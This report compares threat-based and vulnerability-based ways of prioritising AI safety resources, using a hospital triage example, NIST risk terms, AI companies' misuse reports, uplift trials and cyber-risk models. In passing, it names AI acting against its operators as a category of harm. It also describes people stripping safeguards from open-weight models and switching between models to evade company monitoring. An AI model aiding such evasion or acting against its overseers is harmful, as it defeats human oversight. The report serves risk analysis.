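# Allocating AI safety resources: threat-based and vulnerability-based prioritisation

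## What threat, vulnerability and exposure mean, and why a budget forces a ranking

Allocating AI safety resources means deciding which of the harms AI could cause should get money, staff and attention first. These harms have little in common. They include criminals using a chatbot to write malicious software, a medical tool misjudging patients, and an AI system acting against its operators' wishes. A funder, regulator or AI company cannot work on all of them, so it has to rank them. Threat-based prioritisation ranks risks by evidence about likely adversaries and what they can do. An adversary is a person, group or state that intends harm and can adjust its plans to defences. Vulnerability-based prioritisation ranks risks by exposure and weakness, regardless of what might set off the harm. Both approaches are older than AI safety and borrow terms from computer security and disaster planning,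 which use some of the same words for different things.

### The terms, in one hospital

An imaginary hospital's emergency department relies on an AI triage tool that reads each arriving patient's symptoms and vital signs and assigns them a place in the queue.

A threat is a possible source of harm. Analysts describe a threat by identifying who or what could cause the harm, and its capability, aim and opportunity to do so. A gang that encrypts hospital computers and demands payment for the key is a threat. So is a faulty software update, even though it has no aim.

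A weakness is a specific flaw that someone could exploit or that could cause a failure on its own. The server that runs the tool may lack a security patch. The tool may do badly with patients who describe their symptoms in a second language. The department may have no paper procedure to use during a computer outage.

Exposure is how much people, operations or assets come into contact with a source of harm or depend on it. Exposure is high if the tool sorts every patient who arrives, and low if it gives a second opinion on a few minor cases a day, even if the software is bad.

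Vulnerability is how much harm a system or group would suffer if the danger reached it, given its exposure, its weaknesses and its capacity to cope. Two hospitals might run the same tool with the same missing patch, but one keeps experienced triage nurses on every shift while the other cut those posts when the tool arrived. The first is less vulnerable because its nurses could take over within minutes.

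The consequence is the harm that follows: a delay, a missed heart attack, a death.

The technical literature uses "vulnerability" in different senses. *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote mainly for federal computer systems, defines a vulnerability as a flaw in a system, its security procedures, its internal controls or its implementation that a threat source could exploit, such as a missing patch. *Vulnerability* (2017), an entry in the terminology of the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), defines it as the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make a person, community, asset or system more susceptible to a hazard, such as a shortage of nurses. An engineer can sometimes remove a vulnerability in NIST's sense in an afternoon, while reducing vulnerability in the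 UN sense may take years of hiring or building. From here on, this report uses "weakness" for the specific flaw and "vulnerability" for the broader conditions.

Exposure needs a smaller adjustment. UNDRR's *Exposure* (2017) defines it as the people, housing, infrastructure and other assets in hazard-prone areas. Analysts count them, then combine the count with vulnerability and coping capacity to estimate the risk from a given hazard. For software, dependence on a system takes the place of location. NIST gives the example of an organisation that runs no database system and so is not at risk from attacks that insert commands into databases. UNDRR keeps exposure and vulnerability separate, but vulnerability as defined above already takes exposure into account, so multiplying it by exposure would count exposure twice.

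The disaster vocabulary does reach dangers that people create. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* counts hazards of natural, human and mixed origin.

### Four kinds of threat source

"Threat" suggests an enemy, but NIST sorts threat sources into four kinds, and only one of them involves hostile intent.

| Kind of source | What it covers | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | People, groups, organisations or states that seek to exploit dependence on computing | A gang encrypts the triage server |
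| Accidental | Mistakes by people doing their everyday work | An administrator installs the wrong version of the tool |
| Structural | Failures of equipment, environmental controls or software, for instance through ageing | A storage disk wears out |
| Environmental | Natural disasters, and failures of infrastructure outside the organisation's control | A flood cuts the telephone and data lines |

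"Structural" here means a broken machine or program. It is unrelated to structural harm, which arises from incentives and interactions among many actors even if none of them intends it.

One event can have several kinds of causes. In NIST's example, a server could go offline because of a flood of hostile traffic, sabotage by a system administrator, an administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power failure. Users would see the same outage in each case, but an analyst needs different evidence for each cause. For adversaries, NIST asks the analyst to rate capability, intent and targeting. For the other kinds, the analyst rates how far the effects would spread and estimates likelihood from historical records and other data. NIST's suggested scales show how uneven that evidence is. A "moderate" likelihood for an accident, error or act of nature means between one and ten times a year, which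 an assessor can check against a maintenance log. For an attack, it means that the adversary is "somewhat likely" to begin one.

Adversaries also respond to what the defender does. An attacker who meets a new safeguard may wait, pick a less protected target, bring more resources or change method, which NIST calls threat shifting. Strategic risk is risk from an adversary who chooses where to strike after observing the defences. Chance risk is risk from events whose probabilities do not depend on what the defender chooses to protect. A worn disk, for example, will not fail sooner because the hospital bought a better firewall. Most of the difficulty in dividing a budget comes from facing both kinds of risk at once.

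### Three places to start an assessment

An assessor who has these terms still has to begin somewhere, and NIST describes three starting points.

A threat-oriented assessment begins by identifying threat sources and events. The hospital's analyst would ask which gangs attack hospitals, how they get in and what they want, then build scenarios from the answers and look for weaknesses that fit them. When the source is an adversary, the analyst works out the consequences from the adversary's intent.

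An asset/impact-oriented assessment starts with the most important consequences and the assets that the organisation cannot do without. For example, the analyst starts from "patients with heart attacks wait four hours" and works back to everything that could cause it.

A vulnerability-oriented assessment, in NIST's sense, starts with weaknesses and with standing conditions such as a site on a flood plain or a gap in the contingency plan. The analyst then asks what events could cause harm through the unpatched server or the missing paper procedure, and how much harm could result.

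Threat-based prioritisation corresponds to the first of the three terms, threat. Vulnerability-based prioritisation, as defined above, draws on both vulnerability and exposure, because it requires knowing where the flaws are and who would suffer.

NIST notes that all three approaches use the same risk factors and the same tasks in a different order. In principle, an analyst with unlimited time and perfect information would therefore finish with the same list using any of them. But NIST also warns that the starting point can bias the results and leave some risks unidentified, and it recommends a second pass from a different orientation.

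Because assessments are expensive, NIST's guide permits several short cuts. An organisation can drop an attack from its list if it has identified no adversary capable of carrying it out. It can set aside a threat event for the current assessment if it has found no weakness or standing condition that the event could act on. It can also decide in advance not to analyse events below a certain level of impact any further. Each short cut is sensible when the information behind it is complete. When the information is incomplete, the organisation ends up treating adversaries and weaknesses it has not found as if they did not exist, and which risks it drops depends on where the analyst looked first.

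In the hospital, a threat-oriented analyst with good intelligence on extortion gangs and a week to finish may never get to the tool's poor performance with second-language speakers, because gangs have no use for it. The analyst may also describe the gang's attack as a financial loss, since the gang wants money, and overlook the delayed patients. A colleague who starts from weaknesses will find the language problem and the missing patch, but may then spend the week on a long list of flaws that no one is likely to exploit. The colleague who starts from heart attacks will find whatever delays treatment, but could miss a slow theft of patient records.

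An organisation tends to choose its approach based on what it already has. NIST's considerations include the quality and quantity of information on threats, weaknesses and impacts, and the analysis tools available. An intelligence agency will probably start with adversaries, and a hospital regulator with patients. Some specialists hold a firm view on the order. Roger Johnston, a physical-security researcher, would put weaknesses first.

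### What is scarce, and where the next dollar goes

Ron Ross, who co-wrote the guide, explained why ranking is needed when NIST released it: "we cannot protect everything we own or manage to the highest degree."

AI safety is short of several resources, and money is the easiest to count. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest that the grantmaking platform updated on 1 November 2026, lists thirteen funders whose expected giving for 2026 totals about $1.85 billion. The entries for 2025 total roughly $570 million, with two funders' figures missing. These totals are rough because Manifund describes many of the numbers as best guesses, and some money is counted twice when funders give through one another. The largest entry, $1 billion from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is for catastrophic risks, a category broader than AI.

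People are scarcer. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025, with some 600 in technical research and 500 in other work such as governance, up from 400 in total in 2022. The 2025 figure is probably too low, since one commenter pointed to dozens of organisations it left out. Even twice as many people would be a small workforce for the harms listed at the top of this section. The people who choose the grants are scarce too. Manifund estimates that the thirteen funders have about 140 full-time equivalents among them, and the OpenAI Foundation, which is expected to give $250 million in 2026, has three publicly named staff on its AI resilience team.

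Testing time and political attention are harder to measure, but they are also limited, and more money does not readily buy either. Evaluators who spend the weeks before a model's release testing whether it helps with cyberattacks cannot spend those weeks testing its medical advice. A legislature that takes up one AI bill in a session may not return to the subject for years.

The obvious response to scarcity is to rank risks by size and start with the largest. NIST's sample tables show how an assessor might do this. Suppose an attack on the triage server is unlikely, but would probably do harm if it came, and its impact would be very high. The tables combine the low likelihood of an attack and the high likelihood of harm into a moderate overall likelihood. With a very high impact, that makes the attack a high risk. A faulty update that is moderately likely to occur, moderately likely to do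 harm and moderate in its impact is a moderate risk, so it ranks below the attack. NIST leaves the rule for combining ratings to the organisation, and other schemes multiply threat, vulnerability and consequence.

It does not follow that the attack should get the next dollar. What counts for that decision is marginal risk reduction, the expected harm that the next unit of money or labour would prevent. With invented figures:

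| Risk | Patients harmed per year, on average | Harm prevented by the next $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the triage server | 50 | 2, through better intrusion detection |
| Faulty software update | 10 | 6, through a test server that catches bad updates |

The attack is five times as large a risk as the faulty update, but $100,000 does three times as much good when spent on preventing faulty updates. Once the test server is running, four patients a year remain at risk from updates, and a second $100,000 spent on them might help only one, which would make intrusion detection the better purchase.

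If *H*ᵢ(*x*) is the expected harm that remains from risk *i* after the hospital spends *x* on it, then marginal risk reduction is −*H*ᵢ′(*x*), the rate at which that harm falls as spending rises. The hospital should spend its next dollar on the risk where this rate is highest. It has divided its budget well when the rate is equal across all the risks that receive money and no higher for those that receive none. The size of a risk still matters because it limits how much harm spending can remove.

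The rule holds only if returns diminish smoothly and spending on one risk leaves the others unchanged. Returns often don't diminish smoothly, since half a test server catches no bad updates. Spending can also affect more than one risk. If $100,000 spent on drilling staff in paper triage would spare five patients in an attack and three after a bad update, it prevents eight harms, more than either purchase in the table. An analyst who counted its effect on only one of the two risks would still choose the test server, which prevents six. NIST makes the related point that the most effective step is sometimes to redesign the work so that people can carry on when the system is down. An adversary can also switch targets. If better detection sends the gang to the hospital's pharmacy system, some of the two harms prevented will reappear there.

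A ranking by size and a ranking by marginal reduction also need different information. NIST's procedure orders threat events by level of risk and leaves cost-benefit analysis until the organisation chooses its response. The ordering is coarse, since "moderate" runs from 21 to 79 on the suggested 100-point scale. For risks with similar scores, NIST proposes further questions about immediate and future impact, cumulative loss and whether one risk would set off others. None of these questions covers how much a given sum would reduce the risk. The hospital can work that out for a test server from its record of failed updates. A funder choosing between a research grant and a campaign for legislation has no such record, and has to estimate the effect of the spending as well as the size of the danger.

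## Ranking risks by who might cause them

Threat-based prioritisation of AI risks has six steps. The analyst collects evidence on who misuses AI, profiles those adversaries' aims and capabilities, divides their attacks into stages, looks for the stage where they get stuck, estimates how far AI removes that obstacle, and ranks the risks by the harm AI would add. Specialists use the word "uplift" for how much more an actor can achieve with an AI system than without it. Researchers have developed the method furthest for cybercrime, where they can study thousands of past attacks. They also apply it to biological weapons, although there are very few past attacks to study.

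### What companies can see of misuse

Much of the public evidence comes from AI companies' reports on accounts they have closed. *Threat Intelligence* describes how Anthropic gathers this evidence on users of its Claude models. The company learns of suspicious activity from detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners or public sources. Investigators then work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user is. The company bans the accounts involved.

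Most of these reports describe selected cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) covers a large extortion operation, a North Korean employment fraud, and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The September 2026 edition covers operations that Anthropic disrupted over roughly eight months in seven areas of harm, including cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. Such cases show that a kind of misuse exists but not how common it is.

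Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity. The law firm Mishcon de Reya noted in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) that 67.3% of them used AI for offensive tooling such as malware. But the percentage covers only the accounts Anthropic caught. Malware writers may be over-represented, because a request for malicious code is probably easier to detect than a request to polish an email. The 832 accounts may also belong to fewer than 832 adversaries, because one group can open several accounts and come back after a ban. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) includes a probably Russian influence operation that had done so.

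Each AI company sees only part of an operation. The Russian group used ChatGPT to write prompts for videos, apparently to feed into another company's model. OpenAI notes in the February 2026 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that adversaries typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may switch between AI models during an operation. An adversary can also avoid the companies by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The developer cannot monitor how people use those copies.

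Google has approached the problem by starting with hackers it already knew. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. One of their sources was a record of how known hacking groups from more than 20 countries had used Gemini, Google's model. Some of the requests, such as those for research on publicly reported software flaws or commands for managing a company's network, would have looked like a system administrator's ordinary work if a stranger had typed them. Google could classify them because it knew who was asking, but it would not know this about a new adversary.

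### Profiling the adversary

The next step is to use this evidence to describe the adversary, which people who test AI models often do only vaguely. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) argues that testers should specify the adversary before they run a test, much as medical researchers register their analysis plan before a trial. Zhang proposes six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, operational infrastructure, money, and time available for the attack.

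The result of a risk assessment can depend on which adversary it considers. Zhang cites Anthropic's admission in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction. The same model might add little to the work of a rich state with its own weapons laboratories, and might fail to get an untrained individual past the first practical problem. If a test result gives "uplift" without naming the adversary, a funder cannot tell which of these adversaries to worry about. The choice of adversary also matters to companies, because their safety thresholds often refer to a particular class of attacker.

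Zhang's six attributes do not include motive, understandably, since an analyst can more easily find out whether a group has a laboratory than whether it wants to kill people. But a ranking by capability alone would put every competent university biology department near the top.

Technical skill may also be becoming less useful for sorting adversaries. From the 832 banned accounts, Anthropic concluded that orchestration, roughly how an adversary organises AI tools into an operation, now separates high-risk actors from low-risk ones better than technical skill does. According to CyberScoop, the company's September 2026 report similarly concluded that AI had removed the skill advantage state-backed hackers once had over lone criminals. Both conclusions are based on one company's view of the people it caught. If they are right, though, AI can supply the skill that analysts use to sort adversaries,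 and an adversary's profile can go out of date as quickly as the models improve. Money, organisation and patience would then deserve more weight.

### Finding the stage that stops them

An attack is a sequence, and an adversary who fails at one necessary step fails altogether. The Cyberattack Chain, a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven stages:

1. Reconnaissance: researching the target.
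2. Weaponisation: preparing the malicious program or message.
3. Delivery: getting it to the target.
4. Exploitation: using a weakness to break in.
5. Installation: securing a lasting foothold.
6. Command and control: directing the compromised machines from outside.
7. Actions on objectives: stealing the files, or doing whatever else the adversary came to do.

The analyst looks for bottlenecks, the stages where most adversaries give up, because the danger may change a great deal if AI removes one. Speeding up a stage that was already quick and cheap hardly changes the danger.

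Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind built their framework around this idea. They chose seven common types of attack, including phishing (deceptive messages), malware and floods of traffic that knock a service offline, based on how often each type occurs, how much damage it does and how much AI might help. To check where the bottlenecks lie, they picked thirteen damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, such as WannaCry and SolarWinds, and recruited ten of Google's offensive security experts. The experts estimated how many days and how much money a median-skilled Google specialist would need to repeat each stage of an attack without AI. The researchers converted the days into dollars and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

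Weaponisation was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen attacks and accounted for about 36% of the cost on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and accounted for 19%. Exploitation, which gets much of the attention in AI testing, was a bottleneck in four and accounted for about 10%. At these averages, an AI system that halved the cost of weaponisation would make an attack 18% cheaper, while one that halved the cost of exploitation would make it only 5% cheaper. Someone who funds AI testing could use these figures to shift money towards the early stages.

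The figures are rough because only one or two experts made the initial estimates for each attack, and a single case can swing the averages. Leaving out SolarWinds, for example, lowers the average cost of the final stage from $525,000 to $16,500. The experts also had a Google professional in mind. An amateur might find it impossible to do what takes that professional two days, so the amateur's bottleneck may be elsewhere.

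Rodriguez and colleagues then tested an experimental version of the AI model Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished hacking challenges that matched the bottlenecks. It solved 11, including one of the 12 hardest. It succeeded in 40% of attempts at evading detection and hiding the attacker's identity, but in only 6.25% of attempts at exploiting weaknesses. The researchers judged that AI at the time mostly helped attackers work faster and at larger scale, without giving them breakthrough abilities.

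That judgement dates from March 2025 and no longer describes the best models. In the Harvard Gazette article *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, computer scientist Stephen Casper said that models at the level of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are superhuman at persistent cyberattacks and at finding software weaknesses. The stage costs may stay accurate longer than the scores, because they describe attacks without AI. An analyst using the framework now would have to rerun the tests.

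### From obstacles to expected harm

To compare one risk with another, the analyst needs a common unit. The usual formula is:

*expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × damage per success*

The table applies it to a type of cyberattack. All the numbers are invented.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 100 | 100 |
| Attempts per group per year | 0.2 | 0.3 |
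| Chance of success | 5% | 8% |
| Damage per success | $50 million | $50 million |
| Expected loss per year | $50 million | $120 million |

Without AI, the 100 groups make 20 attempts a year and one succeeds. With AI, they make 30 attempts and 2.4 succeed. The uplift, measured as added harm, is $70 million a year.

Suppose the analyst compares this cyberattack with an AI-assisted fraud whose uplift is $40 million a year. If the world contains 100 capable groups, the cyberattack's uplift is $70 million and it ranks first. If there are 10, its uplift is $7 million and it ranks well below the fraud. If there are 1,000, its uplift is $700 million and the fraud looks minor. AI multiplies the loss from the cyberattack by 2.4 in all three cases. An analyst could therefore measure AI's effect on each group perfectly and still rank the risk wrongly by miscounting the groups. Company misuse reports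 are a poor source for that number.

The $70 million is also only the harm that AI adds, not the marginal risk reduction a funder could buy.

### Nine models of AI-enabled cybercrime

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) puts estimates into this formula. The project, led by the research organisation SaferAI, produced nine models, each combining a type of adversary with a target and a method. The adversaries range from amateurs who send phishing emails, through criminal ransomware gangs and skilled saboteurs of infrastructure, to the most capable states, which spy on governments and defence firms.

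The researchers first estimated the loss in a world where attackers get no real help from AI, using police and industry data, past cases and expert review. They then estimated how each factor would change as AI improved, using two sets of test problems as a yardstick, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software weaknesses). For a given problem, an expert estimated how many gangs would attack if an AI system could solve it, how often they would try, how likely each step would be to succeed and how much damage would follow. The researchers repeatedly drew samples from these estimates to get a range for the total loss.

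The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Because the work was so demanding, the nine covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

With AI at the level of October 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios. Amateur phishing rose most, because AI can personalise emails and collect information on recipients. To see what drove each increase, the researchers compared the logarithms of the factors' growth. In the invented example above, attempts grew by a factor of 1.5 and success by 1.6, so attempts account for ln 1.5 / ln 2.4, or 46%, of the increase and success for 54%. No single factor dominated across the nine scenarios, so a defender who assumed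 that AI mainly produces more attacks, or mainly produces better ones, would be wrong about some scenarios.

Expected losses fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large firms, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The rest of the fall seems to be an artefact. The baseline estimates had long tails, and the simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges, which lowered the average. A risk could therefore rank lower because of how an AI model expresses uncertainty.

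In the ransomware scenario, the estimates of human experts can be compared directly with those of experts simulated by the AI model. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. The gap widened when the researchers combined the factors, and the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. The human experts also disagreed with one another much more about quantities than about probabilities, which is a problem for a ranking that depends heavily on the number of attackers.

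Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, but think the results can help with relative judgements such as which risks to put first. That holds only if the errors are similar across scenarios. If the simulated experts underestimate the risk from ransomware tenfold and the risk from phishing twofold, the order may be wrong even though both estimates are too low. Nobody can check whether the errors are similar, because human estimates exist for only one of the nine scenarios. Forecasts of which software flaws attackers will exploit are easier to test, because analysts can wait and see which flaws attackers exploit.

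The choice of scenarios also matters. The researchers favoured attacks with a substantial history and dropped those that seemed unrealistic. They assumed that adversaries have full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, and they did not account for improvements in defences. Each choice is reasonable in a first attempt, but another team could choose differently. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, finds no consensus on the state of the art in this field.

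### Testing one assumed adversary in a laboratory

Researchers can replace some of the guesswork with an experiment in which they give AI to one group, withhold it from another and compare the results. Nobody can run such a trial with a state's best hackers, but it is possible with untrained volunteers, and a common worry about AI and biology is about untrained people.

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Together, their tasks modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the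 leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to be statistically significant.

This null result is weaker evidence than it sounds. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results also showed signs of a modest benefit. The group with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. In an analysis devised after the fact, Hong and colleagues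 pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. With the invented baseline loss of $50 million, that interval gives a loss with AI of between $37 million and $131 million, so AI might reduce the harm or more than double it.

Tests on computers gave a much clearer result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology problems from about 5% to more than 17%. The division into stages offers one explanation, since AI may do much to help novices know what to do but still leave them with the difficulty of doing it by hand. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

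In Zhang's terms, the adversary tested in the trial has almost no knowledge of the field, no organisation and two months. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real novice would have to obtain without attracting attention. They also separated the tasks, so nobody had to carry out the whole process. A trained biologist is a different case, because they can recognise a wrong answer from the AI and ask a better question. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, partly because models and users' skills keep changing. A regulator who moved biological misuse down the list because of this trial would be relying on a finding about novices using models from mid-2025.

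### Adversaries who have left no record

The method works least well for rare, catastrophic attacks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a group has a 1% chance each year of attempting an attack that would cost $500 billion, and a 2% chance of succeeding if it tries. The expected loss is $100 million a year, more than the uplift from all the cyberattacks in the earlier example. Yet the chance of no attempt in fifty years is about 61%. If the yearly chance of an attempt were 0.1%, the expected loss would be only $10 million a year, and the chance of no attempt in fifty years would be 95%. Fifty years without an attempt would therefore be weak evidence about which yearly chance is right, even though the two lead to very different budgets.

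Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) note in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may span a very broad range of plausible values, and that model capability is often used as an imperfect proxy for risk. NIST's shortcut of dropping an attack when no capable adversary is known looks especially risky here, since AI might create a capable adversary after the analysis is finished.

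Defenders of the method can reply that analysts do not have to wait for an attack, because they can describe a future adversary and work out what that adversary would need. Murray and colleagues modelled an AI system that solves every problem on their two tests, and expected losses rose well above those for the AI of October 2025. Their approach is harder to apply to attacks that have never happened. If no amateur has ever tried to sabotage a uranium-processing plant, the baseline is zero and any multiple of it is also zero, so the analyst has to choose a number of attackers outright.

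In October 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published a pre-mortem, an exercise in which analysts imagine that a disaster has happened and work out how it came about. The disaster in this case is an AI-assisted terrorist attack that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Casper, a co-author, said in the Harvard Gazette interview that the group expects such an attack to involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. Closed models with the full range of available protections are much harder to misuse consistently.

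The prediction depends on how quickly capabilities spread. Casper puts open-weight models about six months behind closed ones, so he thinks an open model could match the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. People routinely strip the safeguards from open models, and he counts about 15,000 of these altered versions on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models. He considers the risk of a major attack credible "within months, or a year or two, if not now," but is less certain about biological and chemical attacks, where there has been less open research and no major incident so far.

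This answers part of the objection. Analysts can say something useful about an attack before anyone attempts it, and the forecast about open-weight models is specific enough to check within a few months. But Casper's reasoning is about what future adversaries will be able to do and which models they will use, not how many people would want to use those models for mass violence. In the invented example, that number moved the cyberattack up and down the ranking. The safeguards he recommends, such as removing hazardous research from training data and monitoring users, don't depend on that number, because they would make a poorly protected model safer whoever tried to misuse it.

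## Ranking risks by who and what is exposed

Vulnerability-based prioritisation starts with the people and systems that could be harmed. The analyst lists the systems and groups that matter, measures their exposure, inspects and tests for weaknesses, judges how well people could cope and recover, and ranks the risks by the harm a failure would do. The analyst can do most of this work before deciding what might cause the failure. For example, a hospital can count the patients who depend on its computers even though it cannot count the gangs that might attack it.

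### From a list of systems to a ranking

Suppose a health regulator must decide which of three AI tools to deal with first. A triage tool sorts emergency patients, a dosing checker flags dangerous prescriptions, and a chatbot books appointments. The regulator measures exposure by counting the patients who depend on each tool in a day. Inspectors then test the tools on difficult cases, read the suppliers' contracts and switch each tool off for a drill. They find a weakness in the dosing checker, which runs in a single data centre with no backup. The drill also shows how well staff cope. Triage nurses take over within half a day, but hospitals that have cut their pharmacists need three days to organise checks by hand.

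The regulator can combine these findings:

*harm per failure = patients per day × share harmed per day without the tool × days until staff can cope*

All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Tool | Patients per day | Share harmed | Days until staff cope | Patients harmed per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage tool | 2,000 | 1% | 0.5 | 10 |
| Dosing checker | 5,000 | 0.2% | 3 | 30 |
| Booking chatbot | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 | 4 |

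The dosing checker ranks first because hospitals take so long to replace it, even though the chatbot has the greatest exposure and losing the triage tool does the most harm per day. If hospitals rehired enough pharmacists to take over within half a day, a failure would harm 5 patients instead of 30, though failures would be just as frequent.

The same steps can work for a whole country. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) sorts its measurements into three groups. Vulnerability, in the paper's narrower sense, covers background conditions such as reliance on digital services. Coping capacity covers the immediate response, including medical stockpiles and how quickly organisations install security patches. Adaptive capacity covers slower changes such as training more security staff or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

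Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, using public data on its readiness for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological attacks. They identified possible improvements, including larger stockpiles for health emergencies, screening of chemical and biological purchases, and better security practice across government. But they had no definition of adequate resilience and no comparable scores for other countries, so they could not tell whether Australia was well prepared. Some of the indicators they suggest are distant proxies, such as using the number of people in a country who use GitHub, a code-sharing site, to estimate the supply of cybersecurity professionals.

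Their list of vulnerability indicators for chemical and biological attacks includes the presence of extremist or terrorist groups. This is information about adversaries, which shows how hard it is to leave adversaries out of the assessment.

### The case for starting with weaknesses

Roger Johnston, the physical-security researcher who would put weaknesses first, explained why in *Being Vulnerable to the Threat of Confusing Threats with Vulnerabilities* (2010). He was then assessing vulnerabilities at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. The article is a non-peer-reviewed viewpoint piece about guarding buildings and computers, not AI. By "vulnerability" he means a specific flaw, which this report calls a weakness.

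Johnston's first reason is that weaknesses are easier to study than threats. He argues that threat assessment is largely guesswork about people the assessor has never met and who may not exist. An assessor can test a weakness directly, for example by trying to pick a lock. In his view, records of past incidents do not solve the problem with threat assessment, because they miss rare but catastrophic attacks.

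He also argues that many adversaries can exploit the same weakness. A lock that is easy to pick lets in thieves, spies and vandals, so a better lock hinders them all, including those the organisation has never thought of. He concludes that an organisation that makes a reasonable effort to fix its weaknesses is probably in fairly good shape whoever its adversaries turn out to be. An organisation that understands its adversaries but not its weaknesses is not very secure, because the adversaries will have many ways in.

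Johnston offers no data for that conclusion. He also observes that an adversary can usually choose among several weaknesses, which limits the conclusion because a thief who meets the new lock may try a window. The argument also suits locks better than AI models, because testers can show that a particular trick gets a model to ignore its safeguards, but they cannot show that no other trick would work.

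He concedes that good risk management needs both assessments, because a successful attack requires both an adversary and a weakness to exploit. In his view, looking for weaknesses improves security directly, while studying adversaries helps an organisation decide what kind of security it needs and how much.

He also warns against mistaking a site's features for vulnerabilities. Assessors often list a public road near a facility as a vulnerability, but he regards it as only a feature until someone combines it with an attack scenario. A terrorist might drive a truck bomb along it, a spy might park there to watch the building, or an employee might throw stolen goods over the fence into a waiting truck. A barrier that stops the truck bomb would not stop the spy from watching the building. Without a scenario, the only apparent remedy is to remove the road, which may be expensive, impractical or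 excessive.

AI has many similar features. For example, if every hospital uses the same AI supplier, they are all exposed, but the right fix depends on what could go wrong. Hospitals need a fallback in case of an outage, and they need to test updates before installing them in case one is faulty. Neither measure addresses the risk from the supplier's access to patient records. Some of these scenarios have no adversary, but each has a cause. The analyst can therefore postpone thinking about causes, but only until it is time to choose a fix.

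### One repair against many causes

The value of a broad repair depends on how losses are spread across causes. Suppose a hospital can afford only one of two equally priced measures. The general measure, drilling staff in paper triage, cuts losses from every kind of computer outage by 30%. The targeted measure, better intrusion detection, cuts losses from attacks, the leading cause, by 50%. The figures below are invented and show the number of patients harmed per year.

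| | Attacks | Faulty updates | Power failures | Total | General measure saves | Targeted measure saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 10 | 6 | 4 | 20 | 6 | 5 |
| Hospital B | 16 | 6 | 4 | 26 | 7.8 | 8 |

Hospital A should drill its staff, and Hospital B should buy intrusion detection, though the margin is small. If *L* is the loss from the leading cause and *T* is the total loss, the targeted measure prevents more loss when 0.5*L* > 0.3*T*, that is, when the leading cause makes up more than 60% of the total. Attacks account for 50% of the losses at Hospital A and about 62% at Hospital B. The threshold is always the general measure's percentage reduction divided by the targeted measure's.

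This assumes that the hospital knows its leading cause. Suppose Hospital B wrongly believes that faulty updates do the most damage and buys an equally effective measure against them. It saves 3 patients, when the drills would have saved 7.8. If *p* is the chance that the hospital has identified the right cause, and updates are the only cause it is likely to choose by mistake, the targeted measure saves more patients on average when 8*p* + 3(1 − *p*) > 7.8, or when *p* is above 96%. If attacks harmed 40 patients a year instead of 16, about 71% would be enough. Johnston's complaint that organisations usually get their threats wrong therefore matters most when no cause clearly dominates.

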